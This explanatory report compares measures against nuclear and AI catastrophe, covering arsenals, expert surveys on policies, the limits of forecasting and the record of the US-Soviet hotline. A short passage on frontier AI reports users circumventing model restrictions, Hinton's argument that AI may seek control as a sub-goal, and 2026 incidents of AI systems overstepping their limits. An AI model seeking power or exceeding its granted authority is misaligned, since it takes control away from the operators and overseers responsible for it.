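# Measures to reduce the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, and the evidence that they work

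## The two dangers and what counts as evidence that a measure works

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a single one can destroy a city. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing computer programs or sorting satellite images. Governments, scientists and companies fear that either technology could cause a catastrophe, and they have proposed many measures to make one less likely, including direct communication lines between rival capitals, treaties with inspectors, locks on warheads, and tests of AI models before release. Some are more than sixty years old, and others are only a few years old. Finding out whether a measure has made the world safer is much harder than finding out whether someone has adopted it, which is usually easy.

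### Nuclear weapons and the routes to their use

Nine states hold nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and potentially usable, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The nine states had 4,012 warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and they kept 2,100 to 2,200 of those on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

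| State | With operational forces | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | none or negligible | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none or negligible | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | none or negligible | 60 | 60 |

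All these numbers are estimates, because most nuclear-armed governments publish almost nothing about their stockpiles. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) calls the figures for several states highly uncertain. Its running count for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, gives the same total as SIPRI's. This doesn't independently confirm the total, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda also write SIPRI's chapter on the subject.

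*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan 2019), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sets out four pathways to the use of a nuclear weapon: doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental. In practice these can be grouped into three. The first is deliberate use, where a leader orders a strike of the kind described in the state's declared policy, usually in retaliation. The second is escalation, where a crisis or a conventional war grows into a nuclear one, perhaps without either side having planned it. The third is accident or false alarm, where a machine fails or a person errs. Unauthorised use, by a rogue officer or a thief, is grouped with accidents because many of the same locks and rules guard against both.

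The routes overlap, as Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) point out in *Nuclear Risks*. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states field missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A country under attack from such a missile cannot tell which kind is coming, and a country that bombs the launchers in a conventional war may seem to be attacking its enemy's nuclear force. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. According to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, both sides took deliberate steps to keep that conflict conventional. *World nuclear forces* also describes a pressure to launch early. One incoming missile with several warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, so a leader in a crisis may want to fire before losing them. Russia and the United States have long given this as their reason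 for high alert. This pressure links escalation to false alarms, because a leader who has to act faster has less time to discover that a warning was false.

### Frontier AI models and their dangers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families have included several. A developer trains such a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and code on specialised chips. Engineers call this computing work compute and measure it in operations (FLOP). Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. The same model can draft a letter or write software, and once a company connects it to other programs, it can act on its own as an "agent".

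One danger is misuse. A person who wants to break into computer networks or build a weapon can ask a model for help, and users have written prompts that get around models' restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable of more than 60 specialists held in Washington in February 2026. Participants thought that a wider variety of people could misuse AI than nuclear material, even with protections in place.

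Another danger is that an AI system acts outside the authority its operators gave it. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) summarises a reason to expect this from Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist who left Google in 2023. Hinton argues that an AI system pursues a task through sub-goals, and that gaining control is a likely sub-goal because more power makes almost any task easier. The paper also reports that some experts saw little hard scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence. In 2026, after the paper was published, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their own systems had overstepped their limits. The behaviour therefore does occur, although how far it could go is still in dispute.

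Another concern is the use of AI in military decisions, especially in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The roundtable's participants thought the risk varied widely by use, with research towards the low end and advice to decision-makers among the highest risks. Nuclear-armed states keep their actual uses of AI secret. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many command systems, and that analysts assume its role is mainly support work, such as predicting repairs and running training simulators.

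The two technologies differ in ways that limit what the nuclear record can teach. States built nuclear weapons and keep them under guard, and every weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. SIPRI estimates that about 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 140 tonnes of plutonium are in weapons or available for them worldwide. Private firms build frontier AI models, mostly for commercial customers, and governments have much less control over their work. The models are software, so they are very expensive to develop but cost almost nothing to copy, and inspectors can't count the copies as they can count warheads. Chips are easier to track. McNamara compares tracking them to tracking weapons-grade material, as do several of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Specialists also disagree about what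 harm AI could do, whereas physicists know fairly well what a nuclear explosion does. Hatz nonetheless defends the comparison, arguing that it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### Three kinds of measure

Measures against these dangers are of three kinds, which differ mainly in whose consent they need. One kind is cooperation between states. For nuclear weapons, it covers hotlines, treaty limits, international inspection, and payments that help another country secure or destroy its weapons. For AI, it covers incident channels (standing lines on which governments warn each other of accidents and explain ambiguous events) and any future agreement to limit AI development. All of these measures need another government to agree and keep agreeing. New START, the last treaty that capped the US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace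 it.

The owner of a weapon or the developer of an AI model can adopt or drop technical and organisational protections without needing anyone else to act. One example is a lock that makes a warhead useless without a code. Another is a pre-release test, in which evaluators look for dangerous abilities in an AI model and try out its protections.

Decision-making reforms concern who may order a launch, how quickly, on what information, and how much of the work a machine may do. The obstacle is often a single leader, who would have to accept limits on their own freedom to act.

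No single kind of measure covers every way a disaster could happen. A lock on a nuclear weapon will stop a thief but not a president who means to fire it. A hotline can help only if the danger comes from a misunderstanding.

States' own proposals fall under all three headings. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026) sorts proposals from over 100 official documents, dated 2015 to 2024, into eight categories. Four of these (arms control, multilateral agreements, crisis management and transparency) mainly involve cooperation between states. Operational measures, another category, include both protections, such as reliable command systems, and de-alerting, which lowers the readiness of weapons and so gives leaders more time to decide. States with nuclear weapons tend to stress arms control and de-targeting, which means not aiming missiles at anyone in peacetime, while states without them more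 often ask for smaller stockpiles and de-alerting.

Opatowski tracks how often states bring up a measure and deliberately does not judge which measures work. Frequency would be a poor guide to that anyway. Baklitskiy and Opatowski report on a 2023 meeting of 14 experts from the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They say inadvertent escalation gets so much official attention partly because crisis lines and notifications are familiar tools that don't require a state to change its weapons or national priorities.

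### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a measure works may show only that someone carried it out, for example that two governments set up a hotline or a company ran a test. This is worth checking because many promises are never carried out, but a hotline would meet this standard even if nobody answered it.

Better evidence shows that the measure changed something measurable. For example, warheads left service, inspectors caught a violation, or a developer fixed a dangerous fault that a test had found. Ideal evidence would show whether the measure made catastrophe less likely than it would have been without it.

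The world's warhead count shows how wide the gap between those last two grades can be. Kristensen and colleagues put the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and the total has since fallen by about 83%. The vast majority of that reduction came in the 1990s, though officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements. The Cold War had just ended, and better relations could have produced both the agreements and the cuts. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, so the decline doesn't mean that the danger is falling. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the stockpile of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, though part of that rise reflects a reassessment of Russian forces.

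The experts convened by Baklitskiy and Opatowski held that some risk is inherent in nuclear weapons and essential to deterrence, because the fear of losing control of events helps keep rivals cautious. If so, a measure that prevents accidents could also make leaders a little bolder, and it would be unclear whether the measure reduced risk overall.

### Why quiet years prove so little

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, 81 years ago, but the cryptographer Martin Hellman found that such a record alone makes the chance of nuclear war difficult to estimate. He compares each year to a coin toss, where heads is a nuclear war and tails is none. When he wrote, there had been sixty-six tails in a row.

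Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of *n* years in a row without nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting (1 − *p*)^81 equal to 0.05 gives the highest annual risk consistent with the 81-year record at the 95% level, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%. At that risk, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of 81 years without nuclear war. The record is therefore consistent with any annual risk from zero, where deterrence never fails, to about 3.6%, where nuclear war happens every 28 years or so on average.

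Suppose the risk is 1% a year and states adopt a measure that halves it. The 1% is an illustration, but it is close to the 1.1% a year that the research group Rethink Priorities estimated by combining historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 20 quiet years | Chance of 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no measure, or a useless one) | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5% (the measure halves the risk) | 90% | 61% |
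| 0% (the measure is perfect) | 100% | 100% |

Twenty years without a nuclear war are likely whether or not the measure works, so they are weak evidence that it does. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the measure halved the risk or did nothing should, after those twenty years, raise the probability that it halved the risk from 50% to about 53%. If the two possibilities were instead that the measure eliminated the risk or did nothing, the probability that it worked would rise to 55%. With no other evidence, it would take almost 600 years without a nuclear war to reach odds of twenty to one that the measure had halved the risk. Yet halving the risk has a large effect, reducing the chance of a nuclear war over a century from 63% to 39%.

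The real risk jumps in a crisis and drops afterwards, so the 3.6% is at best a rough ceiling on the average over the whole period and is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

Hellman looks at how the coin behaved on each toss as well as how it landed. If it wobbled on its edge before coming down tails, the wobble is evidence about the risk that year, so near misses become data. But somebody has to judge how near each one came, and historians disagree about that. Another approach splits the risk into scenarios and studies each separately, but the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that analysts must include every class of scenario they can envision, or the total will be too low. With both approaches, the case for a measure is indirect. Analysts show that the measure blocks a particular failure, which they can often test,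 and then argue that this failure makes up a real share of the danger, which is mostly a matter of judgement.

AI has a much shorter record. By the same formula, five years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to 45%. But because AI is software, a developer can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, with and without a protection, and count the failures. No such trial is possible for a nuclear measure like the Cold War hotline. These trials measure behaviour only in the test, however, and someone still has to show that the model behaves the same way outside it.

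## What experts expect each measure to achieve

No trial can measure how much a hotline or a treaty lowers the risk of nuclear war, so researchers have asked specialists for estimates. These estimates are opinions, and the specialists may never find out whether they were right.

### The 2024 survey on nuclear weapons

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind on nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, ran the survey jointly. They surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting contests or had since shown equal skill.

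Experts qualified with at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Most came from universities and think tanks. To avoid a one-sided sample, the researchers asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Participants answered one survey on the causes of nuclear war between March and May 2024 and another on policies between June and August. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

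The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with both estimates, so they don't show which group is more accurate.

Estimates within each group also varied widely around the median. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. People with high estimates pointed to fighting that involves nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to new states and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates cited deterrence and improvements in weapon safety. Some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major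 cities, which they thought unlikely even if someone used a nuclear weapon.

### Six policies and what the participants thought of them

All participants considered the same six policies, and the researchers gave each one a definition and a deadline:

- **Crisis communications network.** All nuclear-armed states join an encrypted network that lets their leaders talk directly, in pairs or in groups, and that keeps working when other communications fail.
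- **Failsafe reviews.** Every nuclear-armed state searches its own forces for ways that a false alarm, a fault or a human error could lead to a launch, and plans how to fix them.
- **AI risk assessment.** The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom agree on a way to assess the risk of AI in nuclear command and control, and suspend the uses they jointly judge to be high-risk. Other uses of AI could continue.
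- **Test ban.** All nuclear-armed states sign and ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.
- **Fissile material cut-off.** The same five states, with India and Pakistan, sign a treaty against making new highly enriched uranium or plutonium for weapons. Existing stocks are exempt.
- **Ending sole authority.** A US president who wants to use nuclear weapons needs approval from the vice president and the Speaker of the House, or from the next officials in line if either is unavailable. They could refuse if they thought the order invalid or contrary to the law of armed conflict.

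Participants estimated how each policy would change the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. Williams and colleagues told them to count only what the policy itself would cause. For a new US-Russian treaty, for example, they were supposed to count the effect of its limits on weapons, but not the fact that two governments able to sign a treaty are probably getting along better.

The table gives the median answers. The figures in brackets are the chance of adoption if a nonprofit received $500 million to campaign for the policy. Adoption here means adoption by a date between January 2029 and January 2033, depending on the policy.

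| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% (25%) | 10% (18%) |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% (30%) | 7% (10%) |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 20% (30%) | 9% (12%) |
| Test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% (10%) | 5% (7%) |
| Ending sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% (20%) | 4% (5%) |
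| Fissile material cut-off | 9% | 3% | 5% (6.5%) | 5% (9%) |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

These are relative cuts. A 25% cut takes a 5% risk down to 3.75%.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about how much the policies would help, but ranked them in nearly the same order. Both groups ranked the crisis network first, and 89% of experts and 95% of superforecasters thought it would lower the risk at least a little. Doubters said that some states have left existing hotlines unanswered, that a hostile government could use the network to spread false information, and that better communication does not address the causes of conflict.

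Critics of failsafe reviews argued that accidents are only a small part of the danger. Other answers in the survey partly support this. If a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030, the median participant in both groups would not change their forecast of a catastrophe. About 15% would lower it, reasoning that the shock would push governments to act. But if a state launched because it wrongly believed it was under attack, the median participant would triple their forecast. Failsafe reviews look for false alarms as well as faulty weapons, so the objection applies to only part of what they do.

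Ending sole authority was the only policy that some participants thought would do harm on its own. Eight percent of experts and 11% of superforecasters said it would raise the risk, because it could slow the United States down in a crisis and make its nuclear threats less believable. Another 28% of experts and 27% of superforecasters expected it to have no effect. Each of the other five policies also had sceptics who expected it to do nothing.

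The estimates for all six policies together are harder to interpret. If the policies worked independently, the experts' median estimates for each one would combine to a cut of about 65%. Their answer was 50%, which implies that the policies overlap and sometimes prevent the same war. The superforecasters' medians combine to only 36%, but they answered 42%, perhaps because they thought the policies would reinforce each other. People asked about a large package may also simply give a large round number.

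The risk is very unlikely to halve this way, because no policy had a median estimated chance of adoption above 20% without extra money. Every nuclear-armed state, including North Korea and Israel, would have to join the network and review its forces.

Some events would raise the forecasts much more than any of the policies would lower them. The median expert gave a 5% chance that fighting between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a single year before 2030, and would roughly triple their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if that happened. They gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by then, which would more than double the forecast. These increases are not strictly comparable with the cuts in the table, because participants could treat an event, but not a policy, as a sign of wider trouble. Still, most of the danger they described comes from wars between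 nuclear powers, which none of the six policies directly prevents.

Smaller groups also judged policies for particular regions. The median expert in a group of 25 thought a successor to New START would cut the risk by 20% and had a 20% chance of adoption. Ten experts on China and the United States thought regular high-level nuclear talks between the two would cut it by 25% and had a 45% chance of adoption. By these estimates, the talks would be as useful as the crisis network and three times as likely to happen, but ten people are too few to support the comparison. Williams and colleagues advise caution with all the regional results.

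### What $500 million might buy

The experts' median estimates in the survey are that a crisis network would cut a 5% risk by a quarter, or 1.25 percentage points, and that a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of the network's adoption from 15% to 25%. The campaign would therefore reduce the risk by an expected 0.125 percentage points.

| Step | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
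| Risk of a catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Fall in that risk if the network exists | 1.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Added chance of adoption from $500 million | 10 points | 8 points |
| Fall in risk that the money buys | 0.125 points | 0.012 points |
| Expected lives saved, at 10 million deaths | 12,500 | 1,200 |
| Cost per expected life | $40,000 | about $417,000 |

The expected number of lives saved is an average over possible futures. In nearly all of them, the funding saves nobody, because governments ignore the campaign or no catastrophe would have happened without it. By the experts' figures, the funding prevents at least 10 million deaths in about one future in 800.

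The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of ten, mainly because they disagree about the baseline risk of catastrophe. US federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the campaign appears to be very good value on either group's estimate, although the calculation is less precise than it looks.

Multiplying the median risk by the median cut can give a figure that matches no participant's own estimate. For example, three experts might put the risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and think the network would cut it by 25%, 5% and 50% respectively. The median risk is 5% and the median cut is 25%, which multiply to 1.25 percentage points. But the reductions the experts expect are 0.25, 0.25 and 10 points, which have a median of 0.25 and a mean of 3.5.

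The order of taking medians and multiplying also affects the results in the real data, even though the participants' answers are the same. Williams and colleagues calculated the fall in risk implied by each participant's own answers, and the medians were 0.85 points for experts and 0.1 for superforecasters, rather than 1.25 and 0.15. The median expert thought the money would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, which would raise it from 15% to 21% rather than 25%, and the median superforecaster's multiplier was 1.3. With these figures, the campaign would save about 5,100 expected lives at about $98,000 each according to the experts, and about 300 at about $1.7 million each according to the superforecasters.

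Other simplifications make the estimate too low. An expected value should use means rather than medians, and the mean is probably well above the median because a minority of experts gave very high forecasts of catastrophe. Ten million deaths is also the survey's minimum for a catastrophe, and a large nuclear war could kill many times more. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness for this reason, since preventing rare but enormous wars probably accounts for much of a policy's value. The cost figure is also uncertain, because the campaign is hypothetical and its budget excludes whatever governments would spend on building and running the network.

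So the estimate is not a sound basis for deciding where to send money, but it shows which beliefs matter. For anyone who doubts the case for the network, the first questions to examine are how large the risk is and whether a campaign could persuade nine governments to act, because the answers to those vary more than the answers about the network itself.

### What AI specialists said

The AI surveys collected opinions about measures or groups of measures, but did not produce comparable estimates of how much each one would reduce the risk.

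In a 2024 survey, 76 specialists rated 27 measures against several types of AI risk. They were generally optimistic, and at least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information did best, with 70% to 91% agreeing they would be effective, depending on the type of risk. Risk assessments before a model's release got 70% to 86%. Audits by outsiders before release also ranked near the top, with 62% to 87%.

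The expert panel in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) was much more pessimistic. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States assessed 11 categories of law and policy for RAND, a US research organisation. They took part in a Delphi study, in which panellists answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the others answered. The panel rated most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more doubtful about feasibility as the rounds went on. It considered mandatory audits among the least promising, alongside mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. It considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising.

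The two groups seem to disagree about audits because they were answering different questions. The 76 specialists judged whether an outside audit would reduce the risk if it took place, and whether it was technically possible. RAND's panel judged whether requiring audits by law was desirable and feasible, and it thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years. A person could easily believe both that a competent outsider would find dangerous faults in a model and that Congress won't require developers to let one in. Some may also think audits useful but object to making them compulsory, for instance because a fixed legal checklist could go out of date.

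The groups also differ in size and nationality, which may explain some of the gap. But they nearly agree on one measure, since incident reporting led the effectiveness ratings and RAND's panel put incentives for disclosure among its two best options. A measure that does well on both tests has a stronger claim than one that does well on only one. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that well-designed disclosure programmes, and legal protection for researchers who look for faults, could come about without the federal government. However, their panel answered a year before the AI incidents of 2026, which could have changed opinions about what is politically feasible.

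A larger Delphi study, published in June 2026, asked about the dangers rather than particular measures. In late 2025, 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if developers and governments carried on as usual. With "pragmatic" mitigations, they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

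The participants clearly expected mitigation to help, but the drop from 18 listed risks to five doesn't measure how much. A risk that fell from 11% to 9% would leave the list, while one that fell from 60% to 15% would stay on it. These figures also aren't comparable with the nuclear ones, because this study counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a serious cyberattack might cause that loss without killing anyone.

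### How far to trust these forecasts

A tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015 produced good evidence that people can learn to forecast political events better. Research teams competed to predict events such as changes of political leadership. During the tournament, the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in groups.

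The judges used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who gave 70% to an event that then happened scores 0.09. Training that took less than an hour improved scores by 6% to 11% over the control group in each of the four years. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers and also co-wrote the nuclear survey, put the advantage of teams over individuals at 23% in the first year. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained forecasters or the teams were better to start with.

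This evidence supports a forecast about nuclear war in 2045 much less strongly. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, most of it concerns questions settled within one to six months. Tournament forecasters also answered many questions and could learn from their mistakes, while nobody has had any practice at predicting nuclear catastrophes.

A deeper problem is that forecasts of a policy's effect can never be scored. Even if governments build the crisis network and no catastrophe happens by 2045, no one will know whether the network cut the risk by 25%, by 15% or not at all. The forecast of catastrophe can eventually be scored, though a single outcome is a poor test.

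Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring, to get some early check on accuracy. Limited evidence suggests that people who do this well are also better at predicting real events. Experts in the top third at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 2%, compared with 25% for those in the bottom third, which suggests treating the highest forecasts with caution. But performance had no significant link with opinions about the policies, so it gives no reason to prefer the experts' 25% for the crisis network to the superforecasters' 15%.

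Experts have a mixed record on long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues checked predictions that experts and non-experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The experts were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that expertise can help with forecasts decades ahead, at least on a slow-moving subject. The two groups made almost the same forecast about nuclear war. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, and 23 non-experts gave 30%.

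In a 2005 survey, 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. None occurred, but the forecast itself implied an 80% chance of that. Its yearly rate of 2.2% is nearly nine times the rate implied by the experts in 2024. The two surveys asked about different events, since a single bomb would have counted in 2005, and it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from that difference and how much from changing moods.

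The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examined expert opinion in 2025 and also found wide disagreement about nuclear escalation. Someone who doesn't know how a war would escalate can't judge where a hotline or a slower launch procedure would interrupt it.

Experts have tended to underestimate progress in AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from two companies reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters were further off than the experts, so their lower estimates of risk do not deserve automatic preference where the technology is changing quickly. Unexpectedly fast progress can also make ratings of AI measures wrong, because an audit that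 could find the dangers of a 2024 model may miss those of a later one.

Who took part also affects the nuclear results. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from Eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East, yet the forecasts of adoption depend heavily on what Russia, China and North Korea would accept. Williams and colleagues concede that the list of policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts believe that stronger arsenals would make war less likely. Experts with more years in the field expected less from the policies than newcomers did, perhaps because they had seen more proposals fail or had just become pessimistic.

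The experts' ranking of the policies is more believable than their estimates of how large the effects would be. Two groups with different backgrounds both ranked the crisis network and failsafe reviews above the test ban and the fissile material cut-off. Both could be making the same mistake, since they have read much of the same material, but the ranking doesn't depend on whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 1%. The experts' written reasons are also useful because some can be checked against the record, such as whether governments answer hotlines in a crisis.

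### Whether forecasting improves government decisions

Some people regard structured forecasting as a safety measure in its own right, arguing that officials misjudge risks partly because their advisers use vague words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds. In a 2018 survey, readers assigned anything from 20% to 80% to the phrase "a real possibility". A study that year found that forecasts became less accurate when researchers replaced exact percentages with broader ranges like those that ordinary words convey.

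Numbers clearly carry more information, but that doesn't establish that governments act on it. The tournament's trials measured the accuracy of forecasts and did not test whether officials who received the better forecasts made better decisions. A president who had heard "30%" might have approved the invasion anyway. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had not made such forecasts a regular part of their reporting. The interviewees described obstacles that included bureaucratic politics, unfamiliarity with the method, and decision-makers who had little interest in probabilities.

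## Hotlines and incident channels between rival governments

A crisis communications network ranked first in the 2024 survey, though doubters pointed to hotlines that governments had left unanswered. The record since 1963 gives some support to both views, because leaders have used hotlines to explain themselves at dangerous moments but have also ignored them when a call might have helped.

### How a channel lowers risk

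A channel helps when a message corrects a leader's wrong guess before the leader acts on it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a letter offering a way to end the crisis. The letter took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full because the US embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and send it in parts. Two days later Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because a broadcast was quicker than a letter.

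A fast message is of little use if the recipient suspects it is forged. A dedicated line addresses this with codes that only the two governments hold. The codes prove who sent a message, but not that the sender is telling the truth.

Governments can also agree beforehand on what they must report. If a radar crew sees a missile rise from the ocean, and the other side has announced a test from that area on that day, the crew already has an innocent explanation. But when tests are routinely announced, an unannounced launch is more alarming. This is useful if the launch is an attack, but dangerous if somebody merely forgot to send the notice.

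### Five agreements between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, and it went into service at the end of August. The two governments chose teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films, because people can mishear speech and a written message gives the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Both governments promised to keep their end working continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to the head of government, but neither promised to send a message in a crisis or to answer one.

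The agreement on nuclear accidents, signed in September 1971, added duties to report. Each government promised to maintain its own protections against accidental and unauthorised launches, and to notify the other of:

- any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war;
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk;
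- planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The duty to report unidentified objects is strange because a government that thinks it may be under attack must consult the suspected attacker, but that is also when a reply would be most useful.

In May 1972 the leaders of the US and Soviet navies signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Their ships had been shadowing each other at close range for years, and in May 1967 a US destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the agreement, ships watching a rival had to stay well clear of it and avoid hampering its manoeuvres. Crews could no longer aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over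 them. The navies also agreed to give several days' warning of dangerous exercises, to report incidents through their attachés, and to meet every year to go over complaints. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships and did not cover submerged submarines.

The 1987 agreement on nuclear risk reduction centres created an office in each capital, staffed around the clock, to exchange notices about missile launches and other matters the governments had promised to report. The centres opened in 1988 and took over routine messages, leaving the hotline for leaders.

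In May 1988, the two governments widened the duty to announce missile launches, which since 1971 had applied only to missiles flying towards the other country. Each side now had to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including tests over its own territory. The notice had to give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would come down.

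### The record of use

The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson that morning, and the two exchanged about 20 messages in six days.

In one exchange, the hotline was used much as intended. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, a US intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, apparently by mistake. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the scene, and Soviet commanders who saw them coming might have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. The explanation clearly arrived, but we can only guess whether Soviet forces would have done anything dangerous without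 it.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would act, with military means if necessary, unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and also turned US warships towards the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold that day. The hotline made both leaders' positions clear, but a clear threat can either end a crisis or escalate it.

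The hotline mattered less in the Middle East war of October 1973. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and President Nixon used it to argue over breaches of a ceasefire, but Brezhnev sent the gravest message of the war through the Soviet ambassador. In that message, on 24 October, he said he might send forces to the region alone. US officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide that night, before they replied. A hotline can clear up confusion that neither side wants, but the Americans were creating some of the uncertainty deliberately. They wanted Moscow to notice the alert and worry about it, so explaining it first on the hotline would have defeated the purpose.

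Leaders can also use the hotline to deceive. President Carter protested over it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, though Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader.

Routine notices have a longer and less eventful record, and probably a better one. Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023 but said it would go on announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, when relations were at their worst in decades, Russia fired a new type of intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that Moscow had sent a warning through the risk reduction centres shortly beforehand. The 1988 agreement did not cover missiles of that range, so Russia apparently chose to give the warning to keep American officers from mistaking the launch for a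 more serious attack.

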